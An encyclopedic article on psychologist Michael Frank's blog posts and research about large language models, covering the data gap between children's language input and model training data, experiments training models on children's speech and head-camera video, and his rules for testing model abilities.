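# Michael C. Frank's "Babies Learning Language" blog posts on ChatGPT and large language models

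## Michael Frank, his blog and its posts on language models

Michael C. Frank is a developmental psychologist at Stanford University who studies how children learn language. Since March 2023 he has also written about ChatGPT and similar systems on his blog, *Babies Learning Language*, and in Twitter threads and journal papers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of text. Frank has published three blog posts on LLMs. In one he asks why LLMs need so much more language than children do to become fluent. The other two are about using LLMs in psychological research and in a university course.

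### Research on early language

Frank graduated from Stanford in 2004 with degrees in comparative literature and Symbolic Systems, the university's cognitive science program. He earned a doctorate at MIT in 2010, then returned to Stanford as an assistant professor. He has directed Symbolic Systems since 2020, according to his curriculum vitae. He came to LLMs from cognitive science, a field that had long used computer models to study the mind.

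His thesis was about how children learn their first words. A child who hears a new word usually has many things in view, and the sound of the word doesn't show which one it refers to. Frank argues that the child works this out by reasoning about what the speaker is trying to do. In 2014, he and Noah Goodman, a Stanford colleague, published a model of this kind in *Inferring word meanings by assuming that speakers are informative*. Suppose two toy animals stand on a table. Both wear a hat, and one also wears a scarf. A speaker points to the animal with the scarf and says that it has a "dax". The word could mean either garment, but a helpful speaker would more likely mention the scarf, because only this animal has one. In a simple version of the model, each possible meaning gets a weight of one divided by the number of objects it fits. The hat gets 1/2 and the scarf gets 1, so the probability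 that "dax" means the scarf is 2/3. A child who reasons this way learns more from a sentence than the words alone convey, and Frank later listed social interaction among the possible reasons why children can learn from so little language.

Much of his other work consists of pooling data that separate laboratories have collected. He gave his reasons in *Domain-specific data repositories for better data sharing in psychology!* (2023), a blog post that does not concern LLMs. Psychologists increasingly deposit their data in general archives, but other researchers hardly ever reuse them, because every laboratory measures things in its own way. Nobody can ask such an archive for all the measurements of self-regulation in children. An archive for one kind of measurement can impose a common format, and then the datasets add up. Frank's group has built four resources on this principle:

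- Wordbank holds parents' reports of their children's vocabulary, for tens of thousands of children and dozens of languages.
- childes-db gives researchers easier access to CHILDES, an older and much-used collection of transcripts of children's conversations.
- Peekbank holds eye-tracking data from experiments on word recognition, in which researchers record where a child looks on hearing a word.
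- MetaLab gathers meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of the same question into one estimate.

All this takes a lot of time and money. Agreeing on the structure of the Peekbank database took many meetings over several years, and Frank writes that there is no money for long-term maintenance.

He also works on replication, repeating published experiments to see whether the results hold. Studies of infants tend to be small, so a single laboratory's finding may be due to chance. Frank helped build ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Its first study, published in 2020, measured how strongly infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. *BI 171 Mike Frank* (2023), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, introduced his work on early word learning and these open datasets to an audience interested in neuroscience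 and AI.

The same concerns shaped what he wrote about LLMs. Early on, he estimated how many words a child hears and compared the figure with the size of a model's training data. He also raised an early complaint about reproducibility, just after OpenAI announced that it would retire Codex, a model that a good deal of published research depended on.

### The blog and the wider record

The stated subjects of Frank's blog, *Babies Learning Language*, are language learning, child development, fatherhood, experimental methods, open science and cognitive theory. Some posts combine fatherhood and research. Well before ChatGPT, for example, Frank used the blog to consider whether his daughter's "BAba" was a word. According to Stanford Magazine's *What the Kids Are Saying These Days*, she stressed the first syllable and let her pitch fall, as speakers do with real words, and she made the sound only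 when a particular book was around, with one or two possible false alarms. Frank decided from this evidence that it was language, but she stopped using it three weeks later. In one of his 2023 threads on LLMs, he discussed the related question of what it takes for a learner to "have" an ability.

Frank's first blog post on LLMs, *AI for psychology workflows hackathon* (2023), began as a Twitter thread on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The thread described a hackathon, a day on which his laboratory tried out LLMs as research tools, and he reposted it on the blog on 27 March. He was impressed that he and his children had been able to use ChatGPT to write birthday poems for their grandmother, something he would have bet against ten years earlier, but he doubted that the laboratory could yet build reliable research procedures on such a system. The same day, he posted a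 second thread, on the scale of language input, and put it on the blog as *Why do LLMs learn so much slower than humans?* His third post on LLMs, *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* (2026), came almost three years later.

| Date | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Twitter | The laboratory's hackathon |
| 27 March 2023 | Twitter | The scale of language input for LLMs and for children |
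| 27 March 2023 | Blog | *AI for psychology workflows hackathon*, the thread of 22 March |
| 27 March 2023 | Blog | *Why do LLMs learn so much slower than humans?*, the thread of the same day |
| 27 March 2023 | Blog | *Domain-specific data repositories for better data sharing in psychology!* |
| 4 April 2023 | Twitter | Rules for testing models |
| 10 April 2023 | Twitter | What it means to "have" an ability |
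| 19 April 2023 | Twitter | LLMs as cognitive models |
| Later in 2023 | Journals | Three short papers on LLMs |
| 3 December 2024 | Blog | Abandoned papers; the fourth ManyBabies project |
| 11 June 2025 | Blog | Two book recommendations |
| 23 July 2025 | Blog | A review of Nicole Rust's *Elusive Cures* |
| 16 February 2026 | Blog | *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* |

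Three of the threads correspond to short papers. The 27 March thread on language input corresponds to Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*; the 4 April testing rules to Frank (2023), *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, in *Nature Reviews Psychology*; and the 19 April thread to *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023), in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It appears from the blog's archive that Frank never posted the testing rules there, although they are among his most practical writing on the subject.

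Frank posted nothing on the blog between 27 March 2023 and December 2024, and since then he has written mostly about other subjects. In June 2025 he recommended a book on political persuasion and another on fraud in Alzheimer's research. In *Book review* (2025) he praised *Elusive Cures*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust's account of why basic brain research has produced so few treatments. Neither post discusses AI, but in the review Frank comments on models in general. He writes that he had often been sceptical of theories that treat the mind as a complex dynamical system, because many of their users skip the systematic comparison and evaluation of models that he thinks cognitive modelling needs. On 6 May 2026 the February post was still the newest on the blog.

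The blog covers Frank's initial questions about LLMs but little of his later work, which he continued elsewhere during the gap in posts. From 2024 he and his collaborators published experiments on language models, including one on whether speech addressed to children makes good training data and another on whether awkward test formats hide what small models can do. In 2025 he and Goodman published a review of AI systems as models of the mind. He also discussed the subject in interviews. Russ Altman, interviewing him for Stanford Engineering, mentioned a 16-month-old granddaughter who was learning to talk in a rich environment but without "a ton of data". The podcast Many Minds refers listeners to the "baby steps" paper and the review of AI systems as cognitive models.

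Frank makes no argument about AI risk or regulation in any of the three posts, and the problems he attributes to AI in 2026 concern education.

### Tokens, prompts and generations

An LLM takes in text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare one may take several.

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 produces an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 an error of about 4.6. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Nobody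 gives the model grammar rules or a dictionary, so anything it encodes about grammar or word meanings is there because it improved the model's predictions.

Psychologists call −log *p* surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context. In a 2023 paper, Frank and three colleagues used surprisal from language models to predict the age at which children learn particular words, in five languages. He began writing about language models for a wider audience that same year.

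Once the model is trained, a user gives it a prompt, which is text to continue or answer. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Each answer is called a generation. The software normally picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different generations. This makes it harder for scientists to repeat an analysis, and it means that a single good or bad answer is poor evidence of what a model can do. Developers also train chatbots such as ChatGPT further by rewarding helpful answers. Without this training, a model might respond to a question by adding more questions instead of answering it.

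### What Frank found new in GPT-3

Frank says LLMs became interesting to him as a psychologist with GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. His reason was few-shot prompting, in which a model is given a few examples in the prompt and does a new task without further training. Until then, the usual method had been to train a model further for each task, often on thousands of examples with correct answers. In a few-shot prompt, a user might write "hot, cold; tall, short; early, late; heavy", and a capable model would continue with "light". The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model has not learned opposites from these three pairs in the way it learned during training.

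In the thread of 27 March 2023, Frank wrote that this behaviour "felt radically unexpected and new". It suggested to him that the model had abstract representations of tasks. The inference is roughly that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, has to identify what the pairs have in common and apply it to an unpaired word to continue the list correctly. If it can do the same with translation, arithmetic or rhyme, depending only on the examples it is given, then something inside it seems to represent the task separately from the particular words.

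"Suggested" is the right strength for this claim, because lists of opposites are common on the internet and the examples may only steer the model towards a pattern that appeared many times in its training data. That would make the behaviour less like learning, but it would not entirely refute Frank's point, since a model that can find the right pattern from three examples and extend it to a fourth must still store the pattern in some reusable form. Tasks invented for the purpose are a better test, because they cannot have appeared in the training data.

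Frank wanted to look at LLMs as "cognitive artifacts", things made by people from which psychologists can learn something about how intelligent behaviour arises. He left open whether any of this counts as intelligence, a question on which he noted "huge debate". Few-shot prompting was useful for his purpose because children do something similar. A five-year-old can take on an unfamiliar task after hearing a few sentences of instruction. Frank could therefore compare how much language children and GPT-3 had each received by the time they showed this behaviour. Later models do far more than GPT-3, but they do not change the question of how much language a learner needs before the behaviour first appears.

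## The data gap between children and language models

In his blog post on language input, Frank estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly a thousand times as much language as a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read, and closer to 80,000 times as much as a five-year-old from a home with little talk. He calls this difference the data gap. His estimate takes only a few multiplications and depends heavily on which person he compares with the model.

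### How large the gap is

Frank starts from GPT-3's training data of 500 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 375 billion words, which he rounds to 400 billion.

Frank sets an upper and a lower bound on how many words a person takes in. For the upper bound, he takes a child who hears up to about a million words a month, or some 200 million by the age of 20. He supposes that this child starts reading at ten and finishes a 100,000-word book every week, or about five million words a year. He doubles that figure to be safe, so ten years of reading add 100 million words and bring the total to 300 million. For the lower bound, he takes a child who hears perhaps 100,000 words a month and gains little from reading. This child has heard about 5 million words by the age of five and 20 million by 20.

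| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3's 400 billion words, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 5 million | 80,000 |
| 20-year-old, little talk and little reading | 20 million | 20,000 |
| Five-year-old, much talk at home | 60 million | about 6,700 |
| 20-year-old, much talk and much reading | 300 million | about 1,300 |

Frank concluded that the gap is four to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That holds only for the lower bound on human input. Compared with a literate adult's input, the gap is just over three orders of magnitude. Frank had a reason to prefer the lower bound, though. A five-year-old who has heard only 5 million words can already reason about a new task from spoken instructions, so a person evidently needs no more than that. The model should also be judged by the minimum it needs, but that estimate is weaker, because GPT-3 might have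 behaved the same way with less training data than OpenAI happened to use.

The 500 billion tokens are also the size of the whole collection, not the amount of text GPT-3 processed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model reports 300 billion training tokens, because training went through Wikipedia several times but covered less than half of the web pages. Using this figure lowers the multiples from 80,000 to 45,000 and from 1,300 to 750, which is a small change when the comparison is in factors of ten.

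Later in 2023, in *Bridging the data gap*, Frank assumed that a keen reader reads two or three books a week, which raised the upper bound to 400 million words. His graph shows a gap of three to five orders of magnitude between people and two models, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the latter trained on a trillion tokens. In the abstract of his talk *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes as much as six. By 2026 the usual training set had grown again. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, compare the 10 to 100 million words of early childhood with 1 to 10 trillion for modern models, a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month,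 that is about 1.1 trillion words, which is consistent with the other figures.

The gap has widened because developers now use more text to build models that can do far more than any five-year-old. GPT-3 is therefore still the better comparison for how much language a learner needs before it can take on a new task.

In August 2026 Frank reversed the comparison by considering a model given as much language as a child. In remarks quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), he told MIT Technology Review that toddlers produce sentences after about 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, becomes a "nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million. This comparison is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much text a company chose to buy or collect.

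### Four explanations

Frank offered four possible explanations in the post and built scenarios from them, without choosing one.

The first possible explanation is innate knowledge. Some psychologists hold that infants are born with "core knowledge", a basic understanding of objects, agents, events and number. A child who already expects the world to contain lasting objects and people with goals has far fewer meanings to consider for a new word. An LLM has to learn all of this from text. In a weaker version of this view, only the brain's way of learning is innate, and it leads quickly to the right concepts. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, holds that "Humans are intelligent from the start" (quoted in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*). Frank associates this view with classic nativist psychology, in which innate knowledge and ordinary experience together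 are enough to explain the gap.

Another possibility is grounding, the connection of words to what a person sees, hears, touches or does. A child may hear "ball" while holding one, so counting the words a child hears leaves out most of the information that comes with them. Frank wrote that he had heard AI researchers express the hope that models would need less text to learn common-sense reasoning once they received perceptual input.

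Children also learn language from people who are trying to communicate with them. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank says that a baby on the floor can't understand its parents' conversation about a credit card bill. But when a parent talks in short, repetitive phrases about the toy the baby is playing with, and looks and points at it, the baby has a good chance of working out what the words mean. Older children can also ask for help. To see whether they would, Frank's group showed children a ball and a second toy and asked for the "blicket", a made-up word. In another of his scenarios, children learn language mostly through grounded experience and this kind of active, social learning, and need little inborn knowledge.

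Frank saw some support for the social explanation in how much human feedback had improved ChatGPT's conversation. This is weak evidence, because developers add the feedback after the model has processed hundreds of billions of words, and the feedback shapes how the model answers more than how much language it needs.

Caroline Rowland, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, and her colleagues have gone furthest with the active part of this explanation. In their 2025 framework, how children learn from information matters more than how much of it they get. A baby who begins to crawl can reach new toys, and one who points at something gets to hear about it, so children keep creating their own opportunities to learn as their bodies and social skills develop. The framework, which combines findings from several fields, makes a good case that children's experience suits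 them, but the institute gives no estimate of how many fewer words children need because of this activity.

In reading-group notes on Frank's paper, Lisa Pearl, who studies language acquisition, objected to the social explanation. Pearl argued that social interaction helps children because they absorb more of what they hear in such settings. LLMs have no trouble absorbing their data, so they may not need this help, and researchers can't tell until they know why it helps children. The objection is strong if interaction mainly keeps a child's attention. If children ignore most of the million words a month around them, they learn from even less language than Frank's figures suggest, and the gap is larger. The objection is weaker if interaction supplies information. A parent's gaze can show which object a word refers to, and a model can't get that from a transcript of the same sentence, however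 well it absorbs the text.

Finally, the tests may be unequal. People expect ChatGPT to reason about everything on the internet, while psychologists ask a five-year-old to do one simple task, often with a lot of support. Pearl pointed to a precedent in research on how infants find word boundaries in continuous speech. Computer models of this process did poorly when researchers required adult-like accuracy, but most did fine on the tasks that psychologists give to infants. Frank doubts that fairer tests would close the whole gap, because adults pass most of the tests designed for LLMs after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of the language that LLMs train on.

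### Models trained on children's speech

If the language that children hear is especially good for learning, a model should learn more from it than from the same amount of other text. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Frank tested this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), using about 29 million words of English from the CHILDES transcripts. Models trained on the transcripts did no better than models trained on other text, and a mixture of sources worked better. Ordering the conversations by the child's age, to match the order in which children hear them, made little difference.

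The mixture came from BabyLM, a competition held yearly since 2023 to train language models on about as much language as a child receives. Frank had welcomed the competition in his post. In the paper that followed, he worried that even the best model might fail without coherent, interactive dialogue about the here and now. So far, training on dialogue has not solved the problem. The model in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), which learned from dialogue, scored 65.5% on a test called Zorro, compared with 77.7% for a baseline trained on the full BabyLM data. Zorro tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

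*Baby Scale* used recordings of individual families. They come from BabyView, a project in which parents put small cameras on their children's heads at home. Feng and colleagues took transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, with children between 6 and 36 months old, and trained separate models on each family's speech and on combinations of families. For the smaller of the standard GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, the main results were:

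| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| The largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

Guessing gives 50% on both tests. Grammar scores improved steadily with more speech, but scores on world knowledge, such as which of two events is plausible, did not improve. Scores also stayed close to chance on a test of whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of its category. So the size of the gap depends on the ability. A model can learn some grammar from very little speech, which Frank's phrase "nonsense generator" doesn't reflect, but it gains almost none of a child's understanding. The world-knowledge result needs some caution because all 20 families together supplied less language than Frank's lower bound for a five-year-old.

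The same researchers also trained models on up to 200 million tokens of simple conversations between children and adults, written by GPT-4. On all the tests, each tenfold increase in text raised scores by roughly the same amount. For most models and tests, this relationship differed from the one for real family speech, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the artificial conversations are richer and more varied. But they aren't a fair substitute for a child's experience, because GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text before it wrote them.

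Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. The best predictors of a model's score included how much the child talked and how varied the grammar was, which fits research on children. But Feng and colleagues examined 175 features across only 25 training sets, so some would look important by chance. The models also didn't help predict when children learn particular words, since a word's surprisal was a worse predictor than its frequency.

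All these experiments used transcripts, so they test the words children hear but not the role of the person saying them. BabyLM tried to approximate interaction by including a track in which a small model learns from a larger one. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), for example, the small model writes stories and learns from the scores that Llama 3.1, a much larger model, gives them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the track outperformed the models trained on text alone. This is evidence against one way of adding interaction, but it leaves Rowland's account largely untested, because a score from another model is a poor substitute for a parent who is looking at the same toy as the child.

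### Models trained on head-camera video

Early results for the grounding explanation were encouraging. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera, and it learned to connect some words with objects. Scientific American reported that the gap between human and machine learning could narrow dramatically with the right type of data.

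A larger test was much less encouraging. For *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), including Frank, trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView video and on three other collections of similar size. One kind learned by matching pictures with text, and the other by writing captions. The team first measured how closely words and pictures match in each collection. An existing model rated how well each picture fitted its accompanying words, then rated random pairs. The match score is near 0 if the two sets of ratings look alike and 1 if they are entirely different. The team then tested the trained models on nouns, adjectives and grammatical constructions, where guessing gives 50%.

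| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Families seldom describe what the child is looking at, and the models learned almost nothing from their talk. To test whether this mismatch was to blame, Lin and colleagues scrambled the photograph captions. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were scrambled, and to 48.8% when all of them were. The model therefore learned more from photographs with only a quarter of their captions intact than from the children's videos.

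Adding pictures didn't make the models better at language either. On text-only tests, GPT-2 trained on the BabyView transcripts scored 58.8% before it learned to caption the videos and 54.6% afterwards. In BabyLM's track for models that learn from both images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baselines. Perceptual input alone doesn't seem to reduce the need for text, at least with current methods. Grounding may still matter for children, who do learn from scenes like those in the videos. Lin and colleagues suspect that a successful model would have to follow gaze and pointing, connect words with actions, and keep track of what people were just talking about.

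Another 2026 experiment shows that the recordings are good enough to learn from. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), again with Frank, trained a vision model without language on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. The model receives one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, but the model has to infer how they moved from the few visible patches of the second. The researchers can then use the model to identify objects by shifting one patch of a picture. They treat whatever the model predicts will move with that patch as part of the same object.

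The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away, without any training on the tasks. It also came close to 100% on most tests of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. A version trained on just 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

This bears on the innate-knowledge explanation because nobody had given the model a concept of an object. Its designers did carefully choose how it learns, but Aw and colleagues distinguish such inborn machinery from inborn content. Their result weakens the argument that babies must be born knowing about objects because their experience is too limited to teach them. It doesn't settle the question, because the physics tests left out object permanence (the understanding that a hidden object still exists). Also, a model that learns to see may be no better at learning to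 talk.

### Results that would separate the explanations

Frank allows that several of the explanations may be true at once. Experiments can still tell them apart by changing either the learner or its experience while keeping the other the same.

BabyLM limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words, but lets them go through the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The organisers hope to learn which factors make human learning so efficient, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). They also have practical reasons: small models are cheap, and Wilcox (2025) argues that this lets more researchers try risky ideas. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, and changes which words it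 hides as training proceeds. Better methods can evidently get more out of the same text. But ten passes through 100 million words come to a billion words, more than Frank's keenest reader meets by the age of 20.

Lin and colleagues' challenge is a sharper test of innate knowledge. Entrants may train only on BabyView and may not use models pretrained on other data. If a model with no built-in concepts came close to those trained on the web, it would show that models had lacked a better way of learning, and that core knowledge was unnecessary. If only models with built-in concepts of objects and agents succeeded, nativists would have a much stronger case.

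To test the grounding and social explanations, researchers would need recordings that include gaze, pointing and touch as well as pictures and speech. They could then remove one kind of information at a time. If a model learned language quickly from the full recordings and slowed down only without gaze and pointing, that would support the social explanation. A similar slowdown without touch or vision would support grounding.

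Testing Rowland's account would require two copies of the same model. One would choose what to look at and when to ask a question, and the other would receive a recording of everything the first saw and heard. Both would get the same words and pictures, so if the first learned much more, the advantage would have to come from choosing.

If unequal tests explain the data gap, a model trained on 5 million words should do as well as a five-year-old when both take the same simple test.

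## Testing what a model can do, and using models to study the mind

A researcher comparing a model with a five-year-old needs a test that measures the same ability in both. In the spring of 2023, Frank thought that many tests of LLMs, perhaps most, were deeply flawed. People claimed that LLMs could or could not reason about causes, or about what others believe, sometimes based on one screenshot. In a Twitter thread on 4 April, Frank (2023) listed what an experimental psychologist would want to see before accepting such a claim. He took no side on whether LLMs have these abilities.

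### Rules for claims about models

Frank turned to psychology because ChatGPT's behaviour was not reproducible. Users could not keep using one version of the model or fix the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software picks. He concluded that researchers have to treat chatbots as "non-human subjects", so that one generated response corresponds to one measurement of one person. To show how odd it was to judge a model from a single answer, he pointed out that nobody would stop a stranger in the street, ask about graph colouring (a hard problem in computer science) and announce from the answer whether people can solve such problems.

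A study therefore needs many generations for each test item and many items for each construct (the ability the test is meant to measure). With only a few items, a high score may be due to their peculiarities. Frank considered dozens of each the bare minimum.

Researchers should also use a range of prompts, because a result from one prompt may not hold for others. Children often pass or fail depending on how the experimenter frames a task, and LLMs in 2023 were so sensitive to wording that adding "Let's think step by step" could change the answer.

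Frank also wants an explicit argument that a task measures the construct it is meant to measure. Someone who says that a model has theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, has usually measured something narrower, such as its answers to short stories. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, objects that human psychology tests rely on assumptions that may not hold for LLMs. Her objection makes Frank's rule harder to satisfy, but it is also a reason to have the rule. Evidence that a story measures theory of mind in children does not show that it does so in a model whose training data may include that story.

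Finally, an experiment needs a control condition, which keeps everything about the task the same except the construct. In a typical false-belief story, Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves, someone moves the ball to a box, and the question is where Anna will look for it. In the false-photograph version, Anna photographs the ball in the basket before someone moves it, and the question is where the ball is in the photograph. Both stories require the reader to distinguish an outdated record from the current facts, but only the first involves a belief.

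A missing control can mislead researchers about what a model can do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

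Frank added two more rules after reading the replies to his thread. Test items should be new, so that they cannot have appeared in the model's training data, and researchers should vary whatever settings they can, mainly temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. He referred readers to *Experimentology*, a free textbook on experimental methods that he wrote with seven colleagues, for how the same ideas apply to people.

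### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a model 30 false-belief stories and collects 30 generations for each. The model gets 18 stories right every time and 12 wrong every time, so its accuracy is 60%. The standard error, which measures how far this figure is likely to be off by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the sample size. The result depends on whether the researcher counts the 30 stories or the 900 generations as the sample.

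| Sample | *n* | Standard error | 95% range for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, treated as independent | 900 | 1.6 points | 57% to 63% |
| Stories | 30 | 8.9 points | 42% to 78% |

If each story offers two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. The model scores six standard errors above that by the first calculation and just over one by the second. The second calculation is the right one for a claim about false-belief stories in general, because the model's thirtieth answer to a story adds nothing to its first. Generating a thousand answers per story would still leave the standard error at 8.9 points. The researcher would need 900 stories to reduce it to 1.6.

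Now suppose the researcher adds 30 false-photograph stories and the model scores 60% on these too. The researcher can no longer conclude that the model's correct answers came from reasoning about beliefs, since a model that only keeps track of outdated information would do just as well. The researcher also can't attribute the 12 failures to a particular weakness with beliefs. But the equal scores don't prove that the model lacks theory of mind. With 30 stories in each condition, the standard error of the difference between scores is about 12.6 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.

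Real models can be almost as repetitive as this one. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models the same project management exam five times. No model's accuracy varied by more than 1.6 points between runs, but a model could still be consistently wrong on certain kinds of question. In *CogGym* (2026), which compared models with people across many psychology experiments, raising the number of runs from 5 to 50 did not materially improve the match with human answers. Repeated answers from Claude Opus varied only 10% as much as answers from different people, and those from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from many people. After the first few runs, a researcher usually gains more by writing new items.

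### How a hard test can hide an ability

Most of Frank's rules guard against overestimating what a model can do. Developmental psychologists worry just as much about underestimating children, who may understand something and still fail a test because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. A year after posting his rules, Frank tested how task demands affect models.

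Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured four abilities, each in two formats.

| Ability | Example | Easier format | Harder format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Continue a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of the possible answers | Write the answer |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
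| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability | Ask which word comes next, then read off its probability |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. Hu and Frank describe the easier format as the purer measure. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder by requiring more of the skill being tested, but a long story around the sum also requires other skills.

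Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models generally did better in the easier format, and the advantage was greatest for the small ones. If small models simply lacked the abilities, they should have done badly in both formats. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the advantage in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 60%, so the advantage doesn't shrink merely because a large model scores close to 100% in both formats.

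Model size had a statistically significant effect for analogy, word prediction and, narrowly, grammar, but not for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In the Pythia family, however, the advantage hardly changed with size in most comparisons. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. They also tested OLMo 7B on analogy and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and the easier format revealed both abilities earlier.

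So the model size at which an ability seems to appear depends partly on the test. This is relevant to the suggestion that unequal tests explain some of the data gap. The models are old and small by current standards, and Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal. They also cite a study in which models did better when writing their own answers than when choosing from a list, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately tricky. In 2025 Hu, Frank and two colleagues compared models with children and reported that producing language is harder than understanding it for both.

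Researchers still disagree on how to make such comparisons fair. Hu's (2026) encyclopedia article *AI Model Evaluation* describes one group who want identical tests for people and models, and another who want tests suited to how each works. A written question may be a much greater obstacle for a small model than for an adult, which would make an identical test unfair. On the other hand, researchers can read the probability a model gives to a word, but they can't do this with a child. If they use this more direct measure for models, they should use a more direct measure for children too. Psychologists do this with infants by watching where they look, since infants look towards an object on hearing its name months before they can say it.

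### Infants, aliens and current models

Frank developed the comparison between models and children in his "baby steps" paper. He asks readers to imagine first contact with an alien intelligence. Scientists would want to know whether the aliens shared human concepts and understood other minds, and psychologists have long asked the same about infants. In the abstract, Frank says it is unclear which abstractions lie behind the behaviour of LLMs, and he proposes using developmental methods alongside the usual computational ones to find out.

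Mitchell took up the comparison in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and credited Frank for it. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her written version, gives six principles. Several match Frank's rules, including control experiments and new variations of test items. She also tells researchers to guard against their tendency to see human qualities in machines, to study how a system reaches its answers, and to analyse its errors.

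One of her examples shows how long it can take to find the right control. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. Five years later, other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they changed which scenes included the bounce, infants preferred the puppet from the scenes that had it. The original team disputed this. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks this kind of argument is essential and too rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss replications as "incremental".

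Her own group has found errors of both kinds in tests of models. It gave three models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, visual puzzles in text form and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models produced the right answer, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so accuracy alone overstated their abstract reasoning. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy understated it, because the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the answer wrong, for instance by misjudging the size of the grid. The problem Hu and Frank described therefore also occurs in much larger models.

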